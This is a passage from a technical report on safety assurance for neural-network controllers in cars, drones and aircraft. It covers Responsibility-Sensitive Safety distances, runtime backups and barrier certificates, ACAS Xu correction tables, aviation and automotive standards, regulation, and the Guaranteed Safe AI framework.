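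At a junction, a green light gives a car priority but does not permit it to hit another car stuck in its path. RSS applies similar rules to pedestrians, with different numbers. A person standing in a residential street might start walking, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for half a second of acceleration at 2 metres per second squared, then braking at the same rate. The person would move 50 centimetres in total, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

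When a view is blocked, RSS assumes a limit on how fast hidden road users might be moving, because a car that had to allow for any speed could never pull out past the corner of a building. RSS also lets a driver assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. If that car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the driver behind may hit it without having broken any rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody may be clearly responsible for such a crash.

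### Why obeying the rules prevents collisions

The proof works by induction. A car begins at a safe distance from other cars. The distance must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment the car still has just enough room for the proper response. The response keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or they have stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. If all road users obey the rules and stay within the assumed limits, no collisions occur.

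The car can check separately how each neighbour may limit its acceleration, then apply the strictest limit. The driving network can propose any acceleration, and a small program reduces it if it exceeds that limit.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof for the lengthwise part of RSS, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It also converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can test it in a simulator.

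The original derivation of the formula assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail otherwise. Suppose the rear car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a gap of zero because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car gains 3 metres before it reacts and another 4.5 metres before its speed falls to the front car's, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for this case. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported their work, which was meant to check and improve RSS.

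### Turning the assumptions into a standard

Like RSS, other models of safe driving have to assume something about how hard the car in front might brake. The engineering association IEEE (2022) therefore published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. A developer can use RSS or another model, as long as it takes these assumptions into account.

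A 2026 IEEE status report announces an amendment and a guide. The amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. The guide, IEEE 3321, explains how to apply the standard and includes ways of finding suitable numbers. The 2023 paper *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* does this for four scenarios by deriving limits from recorded traffic and tying them to measurable rates of occurrence. If one driver in a million brakes harder than the limit, the proof does not cover the car behind that driver.

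The standard is weaker than RSS in one respect. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't specify how the automated car itself must behave or how to test for conformity. The standard also doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. In the motorway example, a developer who assumes that other cars brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared would leave a gap of 84 metres. If the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, this gap could be 19 metres too short.

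### Who chooses the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because these limits determine what every driver may expect of others. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes the proof cover more real situations but forces cars to keep longer gaps. Companies currently have most of the influence over IEEE 2846. The working group's eight voting members are Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, and regulators attend occasionally as observers. These companies know the technology, but several would also have to follow the resulting rules.

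No fixed braking limit can cover every situation. Koopman and colleagues point out that owners fit better brakes and tyres, and that a boulder falling in front of a car can stop it faster than any brakes. A car can also hit ice halfway through braking. The researchers calculated safe gaps at 25 metres per second for many combinations of braking ability. The results ranged from 1.4 metres, for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one with poor grip, to 727 metres, for a rear car on ice behind one that might stop instantly.

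A car that always left the longest gap would be impractical in traffic. Even the 103-metre gap in the first example takes 3.4 seconds to drive, and other drivers would keep moving into it. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that an automated car can react faster and brake better than a person, so it can use less cautious values for its own response time and braking. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 39 metres.

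Koopman and colleagues suggest splitting the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "dry, level motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour", each with its own limits. Within each one, RSS can prove that the gap is safe, which leaves uncertainty only about whether the car has picked the right one. The car could switch to more cautious limits before a bridge in freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street. They leave the mathematics of switching to later work.

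*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the numbers continuously. It calculates how hard the car can brake from the grip of the road surface, and lengthens the gap when visibility is poor. With the other figures from the first example, reducing the grip from a dry-road value of 0.8 to 0.4 increases the gap from 40 to 105 metres. But the description of the conditions comes from a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, and if it mistakes ice for a wet road, the gap is too short.

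### What the car does not see

RSS works with positions and speeds, and in most cars neural networks estimate these from camera images and other sensor data. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a car cannot reliably obey the first rule if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead. IEEE's working group explicitly leaves errors of perception and prediction out of its standard. Rules for behaviour therefore don't solve the problem of specifying perception.

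Mobileye treats perception as a separate engineering problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent subsystems able to detect every object. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours. If each subsystem fails with a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Showing that one subsystem meets that rate takes about 95,000 hours without a failure by the zero-failure formula, which is close to their figure.

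A shared cause of failure, as in the earlier example of two sensors in fog, would invalidate this calculation. One joint failure every 100,000 hours would make the combined rate 10,000 times the target.

### A backup that takes over

Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. It allows an unproven controller to run a vehicle with three additions:

- a monitor that checks the vehicle's state many times a second
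- a backup controller simple enough to verify by ordinary means
- a switching rule that hands control to the backup while it can still keep the vehicle safe

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites an older design of this type, the Simplex architecture. Simplex lets engineers upgrade control software safely while a system is running.

Suppose a neural network flies a small drone that must not cross a virtual fence. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the backup can slow the drone by 5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the network accelerates towards the fence at the same rate until the next check. From a speed of 10 metres per second, the drone covers 1.0 metre before that check and reaches 10.5 metres per second, and then needs 11.0 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over unless the fence is at least

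1.0 + 11.0 ≈ 12 metres

away. This is the RSS formula for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second the distance is 44 metres, and at 1 metre per second only 35 centimetres, so the drone can still work close to the fence if it flies slowly. The calculation holds even if the network issues random commands.

The safety rule does depend on how well the backup brakes. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 14.8 metres to stop and crosses the fence by nearly 3 metres. The monitor also needs the drone's actual position. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit of runtime monitoring. A drone can use satellite navigation to check its distance from a fence independently of its camera network, but a car has no such second source for a pedestrian's position.

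An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup needs another safe manoeuvre, such as flying in a circle. The circle's radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 20 metres per second and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is 71 metres, so the backup must begin the turn at least that far from the fence.

*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS distance as the switching rule for air taxis that fly in single file through a corridor. Each aircraft's collision-avoidance system slows it gently when the gap to the one in front approaches that distance. If the assumptions hold, this formally guarantees separation, but it doesn't guarantee the flow of traffic, because when one aircraft slows down, those behind it may have to slow down too.

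### Certificates that look one step ahead

It is harder to find a good switching rule for a vehicle with more complicated movements. The drone's distance from the fence is not enough, because a drone one metre away may be hovering or may be flying too fast to stop. A barrier function combines all the relevant quantities into one number, h, that meets three conditions:

- h is negative in every unsafe state
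- h is zero or positive in every permitted starting state
- if h is zero or positive now, it will be zero or positive one step later

Together, these conditions ensure that the vehicle never reaches an unsafe state, because h starts at zero or above and no step can take it below zero. Such a function is called a safety certificate. *Science of Safe AI* describes never leaving a safe set of states as the traditional definition of safety in control engineering.

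For the drone, a suitable function is

h = x − v²/10

where x is the distance to the fence and v²/10 the braking distance. Ten metres per second at a distance of 12 metres gives h = 2. After one second of full braking, the drone is 4.5 metres from the fence and flying at 5 metres per second, so h is still 2. The monitor can accept any command from the network that keeps h at zero or above until the next check, and brake otherwise. This is the same switching rule as before.

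A certificate can also prove that a network is safe without a backup. The car from the reachability example, whose network corrects its distance x from the lane centre by −0.5x at each step, is at 0.5x one step later. If it must stay within 1 metre of the centre, engineers can use

h = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which is 1 minus the size of x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next position lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h stays positive. The verifier only has to examine one step, and the proof then covers any length of time, whereas the reachability proofs in the ARCH competition covered only fixed periods.

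For realistic vehicles, engineers often cannot find h by hand, so they train a second neural network to represent it. Training does not guarantee the three conditions, but a verifier can check them. To check the third, it searches for a state where h is zero or positive now but becomes negative one step later. The query must include the controller, the vehicle's equations of motion and two copies of h.

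Cersyve, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 verification competition, contains problems of this kind. Its property must hold over the whole bounded state space, so it is global, but it avoids the problem with global robustness because the controller may give different answers in different states.

If h is positive at the edge of the checked region of the state space, the vehicle could leave that region, and the proof would not cover what happens next. Engineers therefore have to make h negative outside the region. The certificate also applies to only one controller and one set of equations. If engineers retrain the controller, they must check the conditions again, but the drone's monitor and backup can stay as they are.

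### A network with a correction table

The designers of ACAS Xu already had a table of the right advice, and used networks only because the table was too large. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), make the table itself the specification. Their design, a Safety Net, combines a network with a small table of its mistakes:

1. Train a network to reproduce the advice in the full table.
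2. Run it on every point of the table's grid.
3. Store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong.
4. In flight, round the current state to the nearest grid point and look it up in the correction table. If it is not there, use the network's answer.

The combined system agrees with the full table at every grid point. It would do so even with a very poor network, but the correction table would be larger.

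Christensen and colleagues tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
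| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit in the flight computer's 512 megabytes and produce advisories far faster than the required one per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS system from 223 to about 20 MiB.

The paper compares these sizes with the 4 GiB needed for a much larger ACAS Xu table, which makes the savings look greater than they are. HCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft, so its grid is far smaller than the ACAS Xu grid. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less space than their Safety Nets take. The test shows that the correction method works, but not that these two systems need a network.

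The full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. A plain list would be far too large at that size, and the Safety Net might be as well. If 40 networks each got 0.35% of the points wrong, the corrections would take more than 2 gigabytes even in the compact format. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a production system would be considerably larger than their test case.

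### Between the grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, and agreement at the grid points alone says nothing about the states between them. The small network from earlier,

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

outputs 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, but 0.5 halfway between. A check at those two points would find perfect agreement with a table of zeros.

Christensen and colleagues avoid such surprises by rounding every state to the nearest grid point before the network sees it. The advice then always matches the table's entry for that point, but it may not suit the actual encounter. In HCAS, the grid's angles are 9 degrees apart, and its distances near 6,000 feet are 2,000 feet apart. At a distance of 5,000 feet, rounding the angle alone can shift the intruder's apparent position by almost 400 feet, which matters because passing within 500 feet counts as a near-collision. The original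 system reduces this problem by blending the scores of neighbouring grid points (interpolation).

An earlier Safety Net study, which Christensen and colleagues describe, gave a stronger guarantee because it also covered the states between grid points. It divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. Any box without a proof went into the correction table. This method takes more computing, and the study included only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to loss of separation. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own method to continuous regions for later work.

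Either version must start with a complete table, because a developer can store a correction only where the right answer is known. Christensen and colleagues therefore train and test their networks on the same data, since they want the network to memorise the table and it never has to generalise. A pedestrian detector has to generalise, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer. The method also does not check the table, so if the table gives bad advice for some encounter, the Safety Net will give the same advice.

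## What do regulators and standards bodies ask for?

A safety rule can prescribe a behaviour, such as braking for a pedestrian; a number, such as a maximum failure rate; or a way of working. Rules written specifically for neural networks mostly prescribe a way of working. The aviation rules were still drafts in December 2026, so a manufacturer that wants to use a neural network in an aircraft has to agree the terms with the authority for each project.

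### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and do not depend on the type of aircraft or equipment. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to answer them (Ryan 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual domains. The terms of reference for the project, RMT.0742, list the laws EASA intends to amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone traffic.

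EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. It also sets an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be and forbids systems that keep learning in service, as EASA explained to the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026, EASA released another concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Concept papers are non-binding guidance, but EASA can refer to them when it sets the conditions for a particular project.

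### Learning assurance

EASA describes what it expects most fully in an earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It calls its method learning assurance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's version is a W because the developer verifies the network twice. The first V covers the trained model on the development computer, and the second covers the program that will run on the aircraft's own hardware.

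For a network that looks for a runway in camera images, the steps would be as follows:

1. **Requirements.** The developer writes down what the detector must do, how reliable it must be and in which conditions it will work. The conditions include properties of the camera, such as brightness and blur from vibration. Experts review them.
2. **Data.** The developer collects and labels pictures that match these conditions, keeps a record of where each came from, and divides them into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the training, and a test set.
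3. **Learning plan.** Before training, the developer chooses the type of network and the training method, and sets acceptable levels for performance, stability and robustness.
4. **Training.** The developer trains the network, usually going back several times to improve the data or the plan.
5. **First verification.** The developer runs the trained model on the test set and checks it against the levels in the plan.
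6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the model into a program for the flight computer, which may mean rounding the weights or simplifying the network.
7. **Second verification.** They run the test set again on the converted program, since the conversion can change its answers.
8. **Final checks.** Reviewers examine the data and the learning process, and engineers test whether the detector meets the requirements from step 1.

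Some requirements appear only during this work. The developer may discover, for example, that the detector needs pictures above a certain contrast. EASA wants the developer to pass every such requirement back to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

### Gaps in the data

EASA wants evidence that the data cover the whole operational design domain. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the pictures in each. Dividing eight conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, into ten intervals each gives 10⁸ boxes, so even one picture per box would require 100 million pictures. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls such evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle. Some conditions don't fit into boxes, since nobody can list every background that might appear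 behind a runway.

EASA acknowledges that judging completeness takes extensive expert work and has to be done case by case. It also leaves developers to work out how to describe the domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a table format for describing it.

For safety-related systems, the test set may not share any data point with the training or validation sets. Neighbouring video frames count as separate data points even though they can be nearly identical, so a careful developer would keep whole flights, or whole airports, out of the training data.

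### A bound on unseen errors

EASA also asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in development. One classic bound, for n training examples, is

gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n]

Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension of the type of network, which is the largest number of inputs that networks of that type can label in every possible way. A more flexible type has a larger d and needs more data.

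If d were 13,000, about the number of parameters in an ACAS Xu network, a million examples would limit the gap only to 26 percentage points at 95% confidence. Limiting it to one in ten thousand, the limit for Durand and colleagues' runway detector, would take about 29 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. For now it points developers to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the network's complexity. One is the zero-failure formula, which requires 30,000 independent approaches for the one-in-ten-thousand limit.

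The process includes a statistical test, but EASA leaves it to the applicant to define and document the acceptable levels, which generally depend on the use.

### The industry standard and its ceiling

Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is due to provide the practical detail. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, the standard also follows the W-shaped development process and reuses as much as possible of existing avionics guidelines. Authorities will probably accept it as a means of compliance.

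The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and ED-324 missed its original publication date of June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The first standard for machine learning in aircraft will initially be narrow. In SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee limited the first issue to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and to networks that no longer change once in service. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for more than Level C, the level for major failures. Durand and colleagues' runway detector would qualify, because they class a missed runway as a major failure. Collision avoidance networks, which researchers have verified most thoroughly, probably would not, because Christensen and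 colleagues note that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could turn an aircraft towards the intruder, with catastrophic results.

Work on actual networks has stayed within the same limit. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C in a few applications, including a runway sign classifier. Dmitriev and colleagues made their case for Level D. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) deals with a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. EASA has tried out parts of its guidance by applying them to a visual landing system from the company Daedalean and, with Boeing, to automatic taxiing. These demonstrations fall far short of certification. There seems to be no public record of a certified aircraft that depends on a neural network at Level A or B.

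One study built a certification argument for ACAS Xu using a neural network combined with a correction table. Christensen and colleagues say the argument counts agreement with the whole lookup table as exhaustive testing against the requirements.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses. The roadmap does not give applicants a method of compliance, so they still have to settle one with the FAA for each project. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to hold regular joint reviews of certification and flight deck automation.

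### Drones

Most drones that fly beyond simple low-risk operations in Europe do not need a full aircraft certificate. Their operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed and EASA accepts. The operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to rate the risk to people on the ground, and the type of airspace to rate the risk of meeting another aircraft. The two ratings together set the operation's level, from SAIL I to SAIL VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence for each of a list of safety objectives.

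SORA prescribes a process, but there are numbers behind it. Version 2.5 associates each step of the scale with a rate at which operators may lose control of the drone:

| Place on the scale | Loss of control per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL II | 10⁻² | 300 |
| SAIL III | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SAIL IV | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| SAIL VI | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |

The last column comes from the zero-failure formula. A manufacturer can realistically fly 3,000 hours, so for modest-risk operations it can test the whole drone without examining the network's internals.

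SORA treats learned functions like other software. At the higher levels, if a software error could contribute to a serious failure, the manufacturer must have developed that software to a standard the authority considers adequate. For a neural network, that standard would be ED-324, which isn't finished.

A designer can avoid the difficulty by keeping safety independent of the network. SORA also requires containment, meaning that the drone must not leave its permitted area and crash among people outside it. A simple device that works independently of the network can provide this by cutting the motors at the boundary. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) likewise recommends conventional fallback mechanisms for AI in air taxis and drones.

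Detecting and avoiding other aircraft is harder to hand over to a simple device. For this task, SORA uses a risk ratio, the collision risk with the avoidance system divided by the risk without it. In the most demanding airspace, the ratio may be at most 0.1. If a set of encounters would produce 1,000 near-collisions without the system, the system can pass with 100, including any it causes itself. The ACAS Xu networks could therefore pass despite Bak and Tran's encounters, in which the networks turned a drone back towards danger.

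### Four standards for cars

Carmakers rely on a group of voluntary standards, each of which deals with a different way for a car to be unsafe.

| Standard | Danger or task it covers | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | A part breaks or contains a design fault | A process, with numbers only for random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Everything works as designed, but the design is not good enough | A process, with a risk target that the maker chooses |
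| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in AI components and their data | A process |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Gaps in the argument that a driverless product is safe | The topics that a safety case must cover |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine a grade from A to D, with the strictest development rules at D. For grade D, the standard sets a target of less than one safety goal violation from random hardware faults per 10⁸ hours, but it sets no such target for software.

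ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a malfunction. When a camera network misses a pedestrian in fog, for example, the computer has usually run the program as built, but the program was not good enough. Engineers following the standard look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as fog, low sun or a person crossing away from a junction, and work to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. Before release, the maker must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard doesn't define an acceptable level.

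ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to machine learning. Its steps resemble EASA's. The maker derives requirements for the AI component, specifies and checks the data, tests the trained model, and monitors it in service. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

UL 4600 is a standard for assessing a finished safety case. A safety case is an argument that usually starts from a claim such as "the car is acceptably safe on these roads" and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. UL 4600 lists topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not specify particular tests or passing scores.

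The AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) supplies ready-made patterns for the part of a safety argument that concerns a neural network. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes their use for the object detector of an automated parking system. Separate branches of the argument are meant to show that the data are suitable, that the design and training are sound, and that the tests verify the result. The structure is general, but all the evidence concerns this one detector.

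### What the law asks of an automated car

The UN regulation on automated driving similarly requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, which an authority audits, and to present a safety case. The authority also tests the car on a track and on roads, and the manufacturer must report on the car's performance after sale. The regulation was not yet in force in December 2026 because the six-month period for objections runs until January 2027.

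The standard of a competent and careful human driver describes a level of performance, but an authority cannot calculate that level from crash statistics, because they combine careful drivers with all the others. The authority therefore has to define what such a driver would do in particular situations.

An older rule for motorway systems, UN Regulation 157, does exactly this. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

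v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time margin needed when braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second is a fixed allowance. If the automated car is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other car must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. This rule fixes a behaviour and the numbers that go with it, and a tester can apply it without knowing whether a neural network is driving.

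The EU adopted its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. They give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though the manufacturer may justify another measure. This limit is a little over a third of the rate for human drivers in the US, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. To show from driving data alone that a vehicle meets the limit, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. At the same speed, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total.

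In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act left much of the detail to later regulations, which the government planned to complete in 2027.

The United States does not require federal approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect, such as failing to stop for school buses. The federal standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and none includes a test of a complete self-driving system. States can add conditions, and California, for instance, requires permits for testing and for commercial service.

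NHTSA regulates some behaviours. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued, requires new cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour in set tests, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The original deadline was September 2029. Such tests apply equally to every design and leave the carmaker free to change the network. But they cover only the staged situations, so a network could pass them all and still fail to detect a child in fog.

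### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. AI that serves as a safety component in a car or an aircraft can count as high-risk, but most of these requirements do not apply directly to its manufacturer. Cars and aircraft already had their own approval systems, so the Act instead obliges the European Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle or aviation law. Article 108 creates this obligation for aviation, and EASA's November proposal is the first result.

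The high-risk provisions were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay makes little immediate difference to car and aircraft makers, because their obligations will depend on when the Commission and EASA finish the rules for each sector.

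### Diligence or performance?

Nearly all these frameworks leave it to the developer to define what is safe enough and to justify that definition. Critics usually complain that an authority then certifies how diligently people worked and learns little about how the product performs. Levy and Perl therefore want a published failure probability.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) raises a different objection, pointing out that neither ED-324 nor EASA's proposal contains a criterion for deciding whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. It argues that clear and unambiguous requirements do not solve this. A company that had never thought of stopped school buses could follow every step of the W, collect excellent data for the conditions on its list and still produce a car that drives past the buses.

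Safety cases have failed in practice too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork. A developer that writes the safety case for its own product has the same temptation to look for evidence that the product is safe.

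The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace their decisions, no matter how well their development is documented. This standard would rule out most neural networks that process camera images.

Defenders of the process reply that a number is useful only if somebody can check it. As Butler and Finelli argued, no test can show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is why regulators approve conventional flight software on the basis of disciplined development. SAE International and EUROCAE also deny that their standard ignores performance. They call it performance-based because the network has to meet thresholds derived from the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA adds that the amount of evidence should match the risk and how far people rely on the system, which a single number for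 all products could not achieve. UL 4600's independent assessment partly addresses the Nimrod problem, provided that the assessor is free to reject a safety case.

The argument that required failure rates are too low to verify by testing is strong for Levels A and B, but the first issue of ED-324 only goes up to Level C. At Level C, the severity scale allows a failure rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to show. A hundred aircraft flying eight hours a day could log those hours in about a year, with the network running in the background without controlling the aircraft. An authority could therefore publish a pass mark and require a test for the systems that the new standard will cover. It would still need much of the learning assurance process, because someone has to check that the test flights represent the weather, airports and runways where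 the network will be used.

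## Could one method give guarantees for all learned systems?

Under most current rules, each developer builds a separate safety argument for each product. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose one framework for every kind of AI system, from cars and household robots to programs that write code. A "guaranteed safe" system would come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
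- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that others can check

This kind of guarantee would cover outcomes as well as outputs, by limiting how likely the aircraft are to collide. The ACAS Xu properties instead restrict the advice a network may give. The network can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the network's outputs lead to acceptable results in the world model.

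Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify such confidence. A million safe miles predict the next million only if conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to sharing the road with them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped engineers bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

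### Grading the three parts

The framework covers a family of methods, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a group of people | Improvised tests |
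| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
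| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
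| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the failure probability |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. A sound proof from an ordinary network verifier reaches Level 9, but the world model and the specification may be much weaker. For example, the image generator in the aircraft taxiing study is only a Level 1 world model, and the specification networks that Xie and colleagues proposed correspond to Level 4.

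### A drone that must avoid a stadium

Suppose a delivery drone has to stay out of the airspace around a stadium. The world model can be very simple. Let x be the drone's distance from the edge of this airspace in metres. Every second, a neural network chooses how far to fly towards the edge, u, which can be anything from −10 to 10 metres. The wind pushes the drone up to 3 metres closer, and the satellite navigation reading r is wrong by at most 2 metres:

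next x = x − u − w, where w ≤ 3

r = x + e, where e lies between −2 and 2

The specification requires x to stay at zero or above for a whole 20-minute flight, with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻⁶.

The verifier then has to show that the network always obeys the rule

u ≤ r − 5

If it does, the drone's next distance from the edge is at least

x − (x + e − 5) − 3 = 2 − e ≥ 0

At the edge, the reading is at least −2, so the rule may require the drone to retreat by 7 metres, which it can do. The same argument applies in every following second, so the drone never enters the airspace as long as the world model is right.

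Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the case where it may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a proved specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

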